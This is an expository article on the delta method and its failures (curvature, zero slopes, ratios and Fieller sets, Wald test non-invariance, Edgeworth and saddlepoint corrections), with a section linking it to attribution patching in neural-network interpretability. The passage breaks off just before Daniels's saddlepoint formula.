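# When linear approximations of uncertainty fail, what statisticians replaced them with, and what carries over to interventions on neural networks

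## The delta method and interventions on a neural network

The delta method is a statistical technique for estimating how uncertain a result is when its inputs are uncertain. It approximates the calculation with a straight line near the input values, so the estimated uncertainty depends only on the line's slope and the uncertainty of the inputs. During the twentieth century, statisticians found where this approximation fails and developed replacements, including Edgeworth series, saddlepoint approximations and the bootstrap. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks now use the same approximation to estimate how a network's output would change if they altered one of its internal parts or removed one of its training examples. They use it because making every change in turn would take too long.

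### Estimates, intervals and coverage

A parameter is a fixed quantity that describes a population, and statisticians usually have to estimate it from a sample. A different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the distribution of estimates over all possible samples is called the sampling distribution. Its standard deviation is the standard error. For the average of n independent observations with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. In practice, statisticians have only one sample, so they can't observe the sampling distribution and have to infer its width from the same data that gave them the estimate.

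Researchers usually report the uncertainty as a confidence interval, often the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* follows Jerzy Neyman in defining a 95% interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals have a 95% probability, in repeated sampling, of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The 95% describes the procedure, so a single published interval, such as 0.72 to 2.88, either contains the true effect or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the belief that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect as a common misreading.

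An interval's stated confidence level also depends on the assumptions behind the procedure. Coverage is how often the procedure captures the true value over repeated samples, and it can fall well below the stated level. Measuring it requires a population whose true value is known. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* took 1,000 samples from each such population, computed an interval from each sample and counted the fraction that included the true value. Because of sampling noise, a measured coverage of 95% from 1,000 samples is compatible with a true coverage of anything from about 93.6% to 96.4%.

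### From a slope to a standard error

Suppose that T is an estimate of a parameter θ, with standard error s, and that the quantity of interest is some function g of the parameter. A Taylor expansion writes g(T) as a sum of terms in the distance between T and θ:

g(T) = g(θ) + g′(θ)(T − θ) + ½ g″(θ)(T − θ)² + remainder

Here g′ is the slope of g and g″ its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The delta method keeps the first two terms and drops the rest. Since g(θ) is a constant, it adds nothing to the variance, and multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. Hence

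Var g(T) ≈ g′(θ)² s²

and the standard error of g(T) is roughly |g′(θ)| s. The true θ is unknown, so in practice statisticians evaluate the slope at T.

With several inputs the same steps lead to a sum over inputs and pairs of inputs, which *Delta Method, Sufficiency principle* (2020), a set of lecture notes, derives line by line. Writing gᵢ for the slope of g with respect to input i,

Var g(T) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ² Var(Tᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ gᵢ gⱼ Cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ)

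The approximate variance depends on the covariances between the estimates as well as their variances. For a ratio of two positive averages that tend to rise and fall together, the covariance enters with a minus sign, so the ratio varies less than it would if the averages were uncorrelated. In several dimensions, the first term the method omits is ½(T − θ)ᵀH(T − θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g.

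Duchi and Nie (2019), in *Lecture 2*, give the standard proof that the curvature term can be dropped. In ordinary problems T − θ is of order 1/√n, so the slope term is too, while the curvature term, which contains the square of T − θ, is of order 1/n. When everything is multiplied by √n, the slope term keeps its size as the sample grows and all the later terms shrink to zero. So if T is approximately normal, g(T) also becomes approximately normal, with its width scaled by the slope. (The argument fails if the slope is exactly zero, because the curvature term is then the largest one left.) The proof only covers the limit of large n and doesn't give a sample size at which the approximation becomes good.

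The review *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results* (2023) concludes that nobody knows for certain when the first paper on the method appeared. A 1938 article by Robert Dorfman has been credited as the first, but the blog post *Dawn of the δ-method* (2016) reports a correction from the statistician Stephen Portnoy that Joseph Doob was already referring to the "well-known δ-method" in 1935.

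### How large a step the line can bear

The delta method can both work and fail for the same function, such as g(θ) = exp(θ). Suppose the estimate T is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The slope of the exponential at 0 is 1, so the delta method gives exp(T) the same standard error as T, which is s. The exact standard deviation of exp(T) is √((exp(s²) − 1) exp(s²)).

| Standard error of T | Delta method, for exp(T) | Exact, for exp(T) |
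|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.16 |

The delta method's answer is within 1% of the true value in the first row but less than half of it in the second. The function and its slope are the same in both rows, but T typically strays further from 0 in the second. For the exponential at 0, the ratio of the omitted curvature term to the slope term is half the distance moved, so it is 5% at a distance of 0.1 and 50% at a distance of 1. With a standard error of 1, including the curvature term raises the answer only from 1 to about 1.22, because the terms beyond it are also large.

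Coverage also falls when the standard error of T is large. A nominal 95% delta-method interval for exp(θ), with the slope taken at the estimate, covers the true value 94.9% of the time when the standard error is 0.1 and about 86% of the time when it is 1. With a standard error of 1, every interval that misses the true value lies entirely below it, and every interval has a negative lower end, although an exponential cannot be negative.

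In a real analysis, the delta method can be accurate for one coefficient and inaccurate for another. UCLA OARC, a university computing office that publishes statistics tutorials, fits a model of which students enrol in an honours programme. Each extra point in mathematics adds 0.132 to the logarithm of the odds of enrolment, with a standard error of 0.0325. Taking the exponential gives an odds ratio of 1.14. The delta method puts its standard error at 0.037, which is accurate to within a tenth of one per cent if the estimated coefficient is normally distributed. The same model has a coefficient for male students of −1.155, with a standard error of 0.434. Under the same assumption, the delta method's standard error for that odds ratio is about 13% too small.

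The error can also go in the other direction. *Illustrating the error in the delta method* (Cook, 2008) tests the method on the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. As the mean of a normal input moves along the curve, the error in the estimated mean of the output follows the shape of the sigmoid's second derivative, as expected when the second-order term is omitted. With the input mean fixed at 1, the variance estimate goes from quite good to very bad as the input's standard deviation increases. At a standard deviation of 5, the delta method estimates an output variance of about 0.97, but a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. All these cases are covered by the condition Feiveson gives in *Explanation of the delta method*, that the input must have a high probability of being close enough to its mean for the Taylor approximation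 to hold.

### Changing a network from the inside

A neural network is also a function, built by applying many simpler functions one after another. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these lists, and the last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A forward pass runs this computation from input to output. A backward pass works through it in reverse and uses the chain rule of calculus to find the slope of one chosen output score with respect to every activation at once.

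Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and neurons, which transform the information at each position. A component is any part that a researcher can change separately, from one neuron at one position to a whole layer.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used early interventions of this general kind to find which neurons and attention heads carried gender bias. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) still describes patching as a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

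*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the saved value. All later layers recompute using that value. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The prompt that supplies the saved activations determines what the experiment can detect. Activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate where the network represents the language of the text.

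In symbols, let a be the component's activation on the prompt under study and a + δ its activation on the other prompt. The difference δ is the patch displacement. Let M(a) be the chosen output score, for instance the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", as a function of that one activation while the prompt and the network's weights stay fixed. The intervention effect is then

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

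Measuring each effect takes a separate forward pass, and there may be very many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of the same effect. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed multiplying the slope of the score at a by the distance the activation moves:

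Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes give the displacement of every component, and one backward pass gives every slope. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes, however many components there are. Activation patching would need 120,000 forward passes to cover the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt, which is about 30,000 times as much computation.

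In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write out the terms the estimate omits. The exact effect is ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives of M. The delta method uses the same expansion, and both it and attribution patching drop everything after the linear term.

| | Delta method | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Function | g, from parameter to quantity of interest | M, from activation to output score |
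| Displacement | T − θ | δ |
| Term kept | ∇g · (T − θ) | ∇M · δ |
| First term dropped | ½ (T − θ)ᵀH(T − θ) | ½ δᵀHδ |

### A random step that shrinks and a fixed one that does not

The delta method describes the spread of results over all the values the random displacement T − θ might take, whereas a researcher who patches a network wants the effect of one particular displacement vector. If M were the exponential function and a were 0, a patch of +1 would change the score by 1.72 and a patch of −1 would change it by −0.63, while the linear approximation gives 1 and −1. The error in a patching estimate therefore depends on the direction of the step as well as its length.

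More important, a statistician can often improve a bad linear approximation by collecting more data. In the exponential example, a hundred times as many observations would reduce the standard error from 1 to 0.1 and make the delta method accurate. Running more prompts doesn't improve the linear estimate for a patch in this way, because δ is fixed by the two prompts being compared and the network's weights. Zhang and Wang prove, under a smoothness condition, that the linear estimate becomes accurate as δ goes to zero, but shrinking δ changes the intervention being measured. Nanda instead bases the case for the method on a plausible guess that replacing one small activation is a small change for the network as a whole, and researchers can find out only by experiment which components this is true for.

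Researchers usually care about a component's average effect over many prompts of one kind. The sampling error of that average falls like 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows, but the error from the linear approximation may not. In an example on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's approximation errors tended to recur from one prompt to the next. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so an average over many prompts can have very little sampling error and still be inaccurate.

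However, the true effect of a patch is easier to measure than a true sampling distribution. Statisticians would have to draw new samples from the population repeatedly to see the sampling distribution, whereas measuring a patch's effect takes only one more forward pass once the other prompt's activations are saved. Kramár and colleagues therefore rank all components by their attribution patching estimates, then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their true effects. This removes false positives with little compute, but it can miss a component with a large true effect if its estimate is near zero, because the component may rank too low to be checked.

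A measured effect is exact only for the run in which the researcher measured it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that responds only when two earlier components, A and B, both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone in a run where both are wrong changes nothing, while corrupting A alone in a run where both are right destroys the behaviour. In a fully linear network, the two changes would have equal and opposite effects. Kadu and colleagues describe the same problem with explanations built from single patches. A head that adds 0.5 to the score may not still add 0.5 after a change to an earlier head, and patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether it does. Measuring the effects of combinations exactly requires more runs, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components.

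Checking takes far more computation when the change is to the training data. Influence functions estimate to first order how a fitted model would change if one training example had a different weight, and verifying this estimate directly requires retraining the model.

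## How the delta method was found to mislead, 1915 to 1985

### Curvature: the correlation coefficient

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. The sample correlation r is a nonlinear function of five averages (of the two quantities, their squares and their product), so the delta method applies to it. For n pairs from a normal population with true correlation ρ, the method gives r a standard error of (1 − ρ²)/√n. If r is 0.9 in a sample of 10 pairs, the estimated standard error is 0.060 and the 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 1.02, although no correlation can exceed 1.

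The sampling distribution is also lopsided. If the true correlation is 0.9, an estimate can be at most 0.1 too high but a good deal more than 0.1 too low. Ronald Fisher derived the exact distribution for normal data in 1915, and over the next few years he developed a different scale for measuring correlation:

z = artanh r = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On the original scale, the standard error depends heavily on the unknown ρ. With 10 pairs it is 0.060 at ρ = 0.9, but 0.093 one standard error lower, at 0.84, and only 0.025 one standard error higher, at 0.96. The slope of z with respect to r is 1/(1 − r²). When the delta method multiplies this slope by (1 − ρ²)/√n, the factors cancel and leave 1/√n, whatever the true correlation. Fisher's refined version is 1/√(n − 3). In the example z is 1.47 with a standard error of 0.378, so its interval runs from 0.73 to 2.21. Converting the two ends back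 into correlations gives 0.62 to 0.98, which stays below 1 and is longer on the lower side. Fisher was still using a linear approximation, but on a scale where it is much more accurate. (The correlation later became a standard test case for bootstrap intervals.)

The same remedy works for the exponential. If T is normal, the interval T ± 1.96s covers θ 95% of the time. The exponential always increases, so exponentiating both ends gives an interval that covers exp(θ) exactly as often. The delta-method interval covered exp(θ) only about 86% of the time when s was 1.

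Theorems on how quickly the distribution of a sample correlation approaches a normal distribution give little help in choosing a sample size. Pinelis and Molzon (2009), in *Optimal-order bounds on the rate of convergence to normality*, proved that the gap between the two distributions shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and they gave an explicit upper limit for it when the true correlation is zero. For two independent normal quantities, that limit is about 217/√n, which is far larger than the actual gap. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative until n exceeds about 47,000.

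### A slope of zero

Suppose a sample average X̄ estimates a mean μ with standard error s = σ/√n, and we want to estimate μ². The slope of μ² is 2μ, so the delta method gives a standard error of 2|μ|s, which is zero when μ is zero. *The Delta Method* (Cunningham, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the correct limit for that case: the distribution of nX̄² approaches that of σ² times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which is the square of a standard normal variable. This limiting distribution has no values below zero and a long upper tail, so a normal approximation stays poor however large the sample.

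In practice software evaluates the slope at X̄, which is almost never exactly zero, so nothing looks wrong in the output. The 95% interval is

X̄² ± 1.96 × 2|X̄|s

The delta method's nominal 95% interval for μ² is X̄² ± 3.92|X̄|s, where s is the standard error of X̄. It contains 0 whenever the z-score |X̄|/s is at most 3.92. If μ is 0, the z-score exceeds 3.92 only about 9 times in 100,000, so the interval covers the true value about 99.99% of the time. This coverage doesn't depend on the sample size, so collecting more data doesn't bring it down to 95%.

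Excess coverage makes real effects harder to detect. If the true mean is three standard errors from 0, the ordinary interval for μ excludes 0 about 85% of the time, while the delta-method interval for μ² excludes 0 only about 18% of the time.

Economists know this problem through the Wald test, which divides the distance between an estimate and its hypothesised value by the standard error, then squares the result. At the 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis if this square, the Wald statistic, exceeds 3.84 (1.96²). For a nonlinear function of the parameters, the standard error comes from the delta method. *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular* (Dufour, Renault and Zinde-Walsh, 2013) points out that testing θ² = 0 instead of θ = 0 divides the Wald statistic by four, although the two hypotheses are equivalent.

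A zero slope can also produce too many rejections. Dufour and colleagues consider the hypothesis that the squares of p parameters sum to zero. If it is true, the statistic behaves like a quarter of the sum of p squared standard normal variables, which grows with p, while the cutoff stays at 3.84. The false rejection rate passes 5% at eight parameters and is about 75% at twenty. In another example, with two restrictions that both hold, the statistic goes to infinity as the sample grows.

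Cunningham tells students that the zero-slope case rarely matters in practice. This is reasonable for routine intervals because few parameters are exactly zero. The advice is less reassuring for tests, because a test's error rate is calculated assuming the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis may put the parameter exactly where the slope is zero. Dufour and colleagues list several economic applications where this can happen, including tests of whether one time series helps predict another.

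The second-order delta method keeps the curvature term. If the slope at θ is zero and T has standard error σ/√n, then

n(g(T) − g(θ)) → ½ g″(θ)σ² × chi-squared with one degree of freedom

For the square, g″ is 2, which gives the limit above. When the slope is not zero and T is normal, the second-order method approximates the mean and variance of g(T) as

mean ≈ g(θ) + ½g″(θ)s²

variance ≈ g′(θ)²s² + ½g″(θ)²s⁴

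The second-order formulas are exact for the square, because its derivatives beyond the second are zero. But they are not enough to construct an interval, because the shape of the distribution changes as μ moves away from zero. When μ is a standard error or two from zero, neither the chi-squared limit nor the normal limit is accurate.

It is simpler to make an interval for μ and square every value in it. If X̄ is exactly one standard error above 0, the delta-method interval for μ² runs from −2.92 to 4.92 in units of s². The interval for μ runs from −0.96 to 2.96 standard errors, and squaring its values gives a range from 0 to 8.76. Since this range contains μ² whenever the original interval contains μ, its coverage is at least 95%.

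### Ratios with a denominator near zero

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for experimental researchers, traces the difficulty to the jump that y/x makes at x = 0. A normally distributed denominator can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio has neither a mean nor a variance, but the delta method still gives a finite standard error. When the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables with mean zero, the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, and the average of many such ratios is as variable as a single one.

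E. C. Fieller published a solution in 1940 that avoids the division. Let X and Y be averages with true means μ_X and μ_Y, standard errors s_X and s_Y, and covariance c, and let λ = μ_Y/μ_X be the ratio of interest. At the true λ, the quantity Y − λX has mean zero. It is a linear combination of X and Y, so if they are jointly normal it is exactly normal, with variance

s_Y² − 2λc + λ²s_X²

With probability 95%, then, the square of Y − λX is at most 3.84 times this variance. Fieller's confidence set is the collection of all values of λ for which that holds. Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic inequality:

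(X² − 3.84s_X²)λ² − 2(XY − 3.84c)λ + (Y² − 3.84s_Y²) ≤ 0

If X is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the coefficient of λ² is positive and the solutions form an ordinary interval. If X is closer to zero than that, the coefficient is negative and the solutions extend to infinity in both directions. They may leave out a finite stretch in the middle, or they may include every number. (When the standard errors come from a small sample, a value from Student's t-distribution replaces 1.96.)

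The following cases use uncorrelated averages, each with a standard error of 1:

| Numerator | Denominator | Delta method, 95% | Fieller, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.30 to 1.30 | 0.38 to 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.05 to 6.39 | below −8.44 or above 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.90 to 2.24 | every number |

With a numerator of 4 and a denominator of 1.5, the delta-method interval for the ratio contains zero, even though a ratio can be zero only if its numerator is, and this numerator is four standard errors from zero. Fieller's set excludes zero. It includes very large positive and negative ratios because the data are compatible with a small denominator of either sign.

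*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* and Franz explain the same result with a picture.

The two averages are the coordinates of a point. Around it is an ellipse whose projection onto each axis is the 95% interval for that average, and two lines from the origin just touch the ellipse. The slopes between those lines form the confidence set for the ratio. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, the lines enclose the vertical direction and the slopes have no upper limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every slope is possible. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) extends the construction to exact confidence sets for a very large class of distributions besides the normal.

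A method for estimating ratios can keep its coverage only if it sometimes produces unbounded confidence sets. If μ_Y stays fixed while μ_X shrinks towards zero, the true ratio grows without limit, but the distribution of the data hardly changes. A method that always produces finite intervals will still produce intervals of much the same size, so it will almost always miss a sufficiently large ratio. Franz calls this result the Gleser–Hwang theorem, after two of the statisticians who proved it. It applies to the delta method and to most bootstrap intervals for ratios. Economists face the same difficulty with weak instruments, where the denominator of an estimated effect is close to zero.

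Fieller's 95% coverage includes the cases where the method returns an unbounded set. A researcher who reports a ratio only when its interval is finite loses that guarantee, and Franz warns that the coverage can then be arbitrarily low. When the denominator is many standard errors from zero, the delta method is a good approximation, and it matters little whether a researcher uses it or Fieller's method.

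### Equivalent hypotheses with different answers

In the autumn of 1983, two young economists at the University of Western Ontario told a seminar that the Wald test could give different results depending on how a researcher arranged the same hypothesis algebraically. Giles recalls in *You had to be there!* (2012) that the more experienced members of the audience were sceptical, since the test had been in wide use for forty years. Gregory and Veall published the result in *Formulating Wald Tests of Nonlinear Restrictions* (1985).

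They studied a linear regression with two coefficients whose product is 1. A researcher can test this as β₁ − 1/β₂ = 0 or as β₁β₂ − 1 = 0. Hansen (2000), in *Edgeworth Expansions for the Wald and GMM Statistics for Nonlinear Restrictions*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 simulated samples per setting. The hypothesis was true in every sample, so a 5% test should have rejected it 5% of the time.

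| True β₁ and β₂ | Sample size | Rejections, β₁ − 1/β₂ = 0 | Rejections, β₁β₂ − 1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 20 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| 10 and 0.1 | 500 | 10.5% | 5.1% |
| 2 and 0.5 | 20 | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 and 1 | 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

The worst results come from dividing by a coefficient near zero. In this design the standard error of β₂ is roughly 1/√n, so with 20 observations a true value of 0.1 is less than half a standard error from zero. A value of 0.1 with 500 observations and a value of 0.5 with 20 are both about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and their rejection rates are similar. But the product form, which avoids division, has the larger error when both coefficients are 1.

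Rearranging a hypothesis about a single coefficient can have the same effect. The manual for the statistics program Stata tests a coefficient in a small model of inflation. The hypothesis β = 2/3 has a p-value of 0.052, while the equivalent hypothesis 1/β = 1.5 has a p-value of 0.134. Taking reciprocals multiplies the size of the z-score by the ratio of the estimate to the hypothesised value, which is about 0.77 here. The two tests agree only when the estimate is very close to the hypothesised value.

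Rewriting a hypothesis with powers can change the z-score much more. Suppose an estimate of β is 2, with a standard error of 0.5. Testing β = 1 gives a z-score of 2. Writing the same hypothesis as β⁵ = 1 gives 0.78, and writing it as β⁻⁵ = 1 gives −24.8. Gárate, Osorio and Crudu (2026), in *An invariant modification of the bilinear form test*, measured the error rates for such hypotheses in 10,000 simulated samples per setting. With 25 observations, the Wald test rejected the true hypothesis 5.8% of the time when it was written as β = 1 and 24.6% of the time when it was written as β⁵ = 1. With 500 observations, the rates were 5.1% and 8.4%.

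The likelihood-ratio test avoids the problem. It compares how probable the data are under the best-fitting parameters overall with how probable they are under the best-fitting parameters that satisfy the hypothesis. Rearranging the hypothesis's equation doesn't change which parameters satisfy it, so the test result stays the same. Hansen tested a related statistic, based on how much the fit worsens under the hypothesis. One version rejected the hypothesis between 3.8% and 5.1% of the time at every setting of the main experiment.

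These tests require refitting the model with the hypothesis imposed, which the Wald test does not. In *The Geometry of the Wald Test*, Davidson (1990) looked for a version of the Wald test that was unaffected by rearrangement and still needed only the original fit. Every fully invariant statistic he considered required calculations as difficult as fitting the restricted model.

### A test statistic that falls as the effect grows

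Hauck and Donner (1977), in *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypothesis in Logit Analysis*, had already found that the Wald test could go wrong on a hypothesis as simple as "this coefficient is zero". Their model was logistic regression, which describes the logarithm of the odds of an outcome. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, sets out their data: two groups of 100, with 25 successes in one of them. The number of successes in the other group, R, can be varied to see how the test responds. The standard error of the difference in log odds is

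√(1/75 + 1/25 + 1/(100 − R) + 1/R)

This formula is itself an application of the delta method, since it multiplies the standard error of each proportion by the slope of the log odds. Working through it for several values of R gives:

| Successes in second group | Difference in log odds | Standard error | Wald z-score | Square root of likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
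| 65 | 1.72 | 0.31 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 91 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 99 | 5.69 | 1.03 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The Wald z-score for the difference in log odds peaks at 91 successes out of 100 and then falls, so 99 successes seem to be no stronger evidence of a difference than 65. As the number of successes, R, approaches 100, the term 1/(100 − R) makes the standard error grow faster than the log odds. The likelihood-ratio statistic keeps rising, as does the Wald z-score for the plain difference between the two proportions, which goes from 6.2 at 65 successes to 16.7 at 99.

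None of these z-scores is close to 1.96, so the fall would not change the test's result in this example. But Hauck and Donner showed that the statistic eventually drops to zero as the estimate moves away from the hypothesis, and that the test's chance of detecting a large enough effect falls to its significance level, such as 5%. Yee adds that the problem can be worse when software uses Wald tests to decide which variables to keep in a model. He proposes checking, after fitting, whether the statistic would rise or fall if the estimate moved slightly further from the hypothesis, and provides software that does this for more than 100 kinds of model.

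### Checking a delta-method result

A few extra calculations can reveal most of these problems. Given an estimate T with standard error s, first compute the slope of g at T, T − s and T + s. If it is close to zero or changes sign, the linear term may be too small to describe the uncertainty, as with the square of a mean near zero. (A slope can also be near zero because the function has flattened out, which happens in neural networks under the name of saturation.)

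The next step is to check how much the slope changes within one standard error of the estimate. For the exponential, the delta method was accurate when the standard error was 0.1, where the slope changes by about 10% in each direction. It was inaccurate when the standard error was 1, where the slope changes by a factor of 2.7. For a ratio whose denominator is 1.5 standard errors from zero, moving the denominator one standard error closer to zero makes the slope with respect to it nine times as steep. For a test, the range checked should extend to the hypothesised value, which may be much more than one standard error away.

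Finally, one can repeat the calculation on another reasonable scale and convert the answer back. In the honours-programme model, the delta-method interval for the mathematics odds ratio is 1.07 to 1.21. Calculating the interval on the log scale and taking exponentials gives 1.07 to 1.22, so the choice of scale hardly matters. But for male students, the delta method gives 0.05 to 0.58 and the log scale gives 0.13 to 0.74. If the coefficient is approximately normal, its exponential is not, so the log-scale interval is preferable.

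## Edgeworth series and saddlepoint approximations, 1905 to 1980

A delta-method interval treats g as a straight line near the estimate and the estimate as normally distributed. The normal approximation can fail even when g is a straight line, for instance when the quantity of interest is an average.

Suppose that the lifetime of a machine part, in years, follows the unit exponential distribution, which has density exp(−x) for positive x and a mean and variance of 1. The average lifetime X̄ of ten parts then has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√10, or 0.316. The sum of ten such lifetimes follows a gamma distribution, so there is an exact formula for the chance that the average exceeds 2:

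P(X̄ > 2) = exp(−20) × (1 + 20 + 20²/2! + … + 20⁹/9!) = 0.004995

The value 2 is 3.162 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has a probability of 0.00078 beyond that point, less than a sixth of the true figure. The exact chance that the average is below 0.2 is 0.0000465, while the normal approximation gives 0.0057, more than 120 times as large. The true distribution has a longer upper tail and a shorter lower tail than the normal curve with the same mean and variance.

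### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. They come from the moment generating function M(t), which is the average value of exp(tX). Its logarithm, K(t), is the cumulant generating function, and the cumulants are the κ's in its expansion:

K(t) = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + κ₄t⁴/4! + …

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive if the upper tail is longer. The fourth compares the weight of the tails with that of a normal distribution with the same variance. For a normal distribution, K(t) is μt + σ²t²/2, so every cumulant after the second is zero. For the unit exponential, K(t) is −log(1 − t), and the first four cumulants are 1, 1, 2 and 6.

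Adding independent quantities multiplies their moment generating functions, so their cumulants add. Let λ₃ = κ₃/σ³ be the skewness of one observation and λ₄ = κ₄/σ⁴ the corresponding fourth cumulant. The standardised average Z = √n(X̄ − μ)/σ then has skewness λ₃/√n and fourth cumulant λ₄/n. For an average of ten exponential variables, these are 0.63 and 0.6. Both shrink to zero as n increases, but the skewness shrinks more slowly, so it is the first thing to correct.

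### Edgeworth's correction for skewness

Francis Edgeworth, an economist and statistician, published a series of such corrections in "The Law of Error" in 1905. The moment generating function of Z is exp(t²/2), which belongs to the standard normal distribution, times exp(λ₃t³/(6√n) + …). If the second factor is close to 1, it is approximately 1 + λ₃t³/(6√n). Converting this back into probabilities gives the one-term Edgeworth expansion:

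P(Z ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) − φ(z) × λ₃/(6√n) × (z² − 1)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and φ(z) is its density. MathWorld lists the next terms in the series, which are proportional to 1/n and depend on λ₄ and λ₃².

If the skewness is positive, the correction makes the upper tail beyond z = 1 heavier and the lower tail beyond z = −1 lighter by the same amount. A standard normal distribution has 2.5% of its probability above 1.96 and 2.5% below −1.96. For ten exponentials, the expansion changes these to 4.3% and 0.7%, and the exact values are 3.9% and 0.6%. The exact tails sum to 4.5%, close to the nominal 5%. Skewness therefore distorts one-sided probabilities much more than two-sided ones, because the errors in the two tails partly cancel.

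For the chance that the average exceeds 2, z is 3.162, z² − 1 is 9, φ(z) is 0.002688 and λ₃/(6√n) is 0.1054. The expansion gives

0.00078 + 0.002688 × 0.1054 × 9 = 0.0033

This is much better than the normal approximation but still a third too low. Including the 1/n terms gives 0.0055, which is 11% too high.

For the chance that the average is below 0.2, z is −2.530 and φ(z) is 0.01626:

0.0057 − 0.01626 × 0.1054 × 5.4 = −0.0036

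With the 1/n terms included, the expansion still gives an impossible probability of −0.0019. It adds a polynomial times φ(z) to the normal probability, and the total can be negative. The polynomial also grows with z, so in the tails the correction is no longer small relative to the normal probability. In the calculation for an average above 2, the correction is more than three times as large as the normal probability.

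Harald Cramér proved in 1928 that the series is uniformly valid, meaning that one bound on its error applies at every z. Counts and other data on an evenly spaced grid need extra terms because their distributions have jumps. But the bound is on the absolute error. An error of 0.0036 would hardly matter for a probability near one half, but here it is nearly 80 times the probability. The expansion works well closer to the centre. The exact chance that the average exceeds 1.2 is 0.2424, while the normal approximation gives 0.2635 and the one-term expansion gives 0.2429.

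To construct an interval, statisticians need the reverse calculation, from a probability to the value that cuts it off. Fisher and Cornish (1937), in *Moments and Cumulants in the Specification of Distributions*, inverted the series for this purpose. If z_p is the normal value for probability p, the corrected value is

z_p + λ₃/(6√n) × (z_p² − 1)

The correction has the same sign at both ends, so with positive skewness it shifts the whole range upwards. For ten exponentials, the normal approximation puts the central 95% of averages between 0.38 and 1.62. The first Cornish–Fisher correction changes these limits to 0.475 and 1.715, close to the exact values of 0.480 and 1.708.

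### Tilting the distribution

Edgeworth's series works best near the mean. In 1954 the statistician Henry Daniels published an approximation that avoids this limitation by moving the mean to the point of interest. *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean*, a textbook chapter, derives it in two ways, one of them by exponential tilting. Suppose we want the density of the average lifetime at x = 2.

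Begin by multiplying the density of a single lifetime by exp(tx) and dividing by M(t), so that the total probability is still 1. A positive t gives large values more weight. The tilted distribution has mean K′(t) and variance K″(t), the first and second derivatives of K, so we choose t to satisfy

K′(t) = x

For the unit exponential, K′(t) is 1/(1 − t), which equals 2 when t is 1/2. The tilted distribution is also exponential, with mean 2 and variance 4.

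The next step is to apply the normal approximation to the tilted distribution. The average of ten tilted lifetimes has mean 2 and variance 0.4, and a normal density with that variance has height 1/√(2π × 0.4) = 0.631 at its centre. The skewness term in Edgeworth's series for a density is zero at the centre, so the error here is proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The last step is to undo the tilt. Tilting multiplied the density of the whole sample by exp(t × the sum of the observations − nK(t)). All samples with an average of x have the same sum, nx, so the tilt multiplied their densities by the same factor, and dividing by that factor adds no error. In the example, this means multiplying 0.631 by exp(10 × (0.6931 − 1)) = 0.0465, which gives 0.0293. The exact density is 0.0291.

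Put together, the steps give Daniels's formula for the density of an average:

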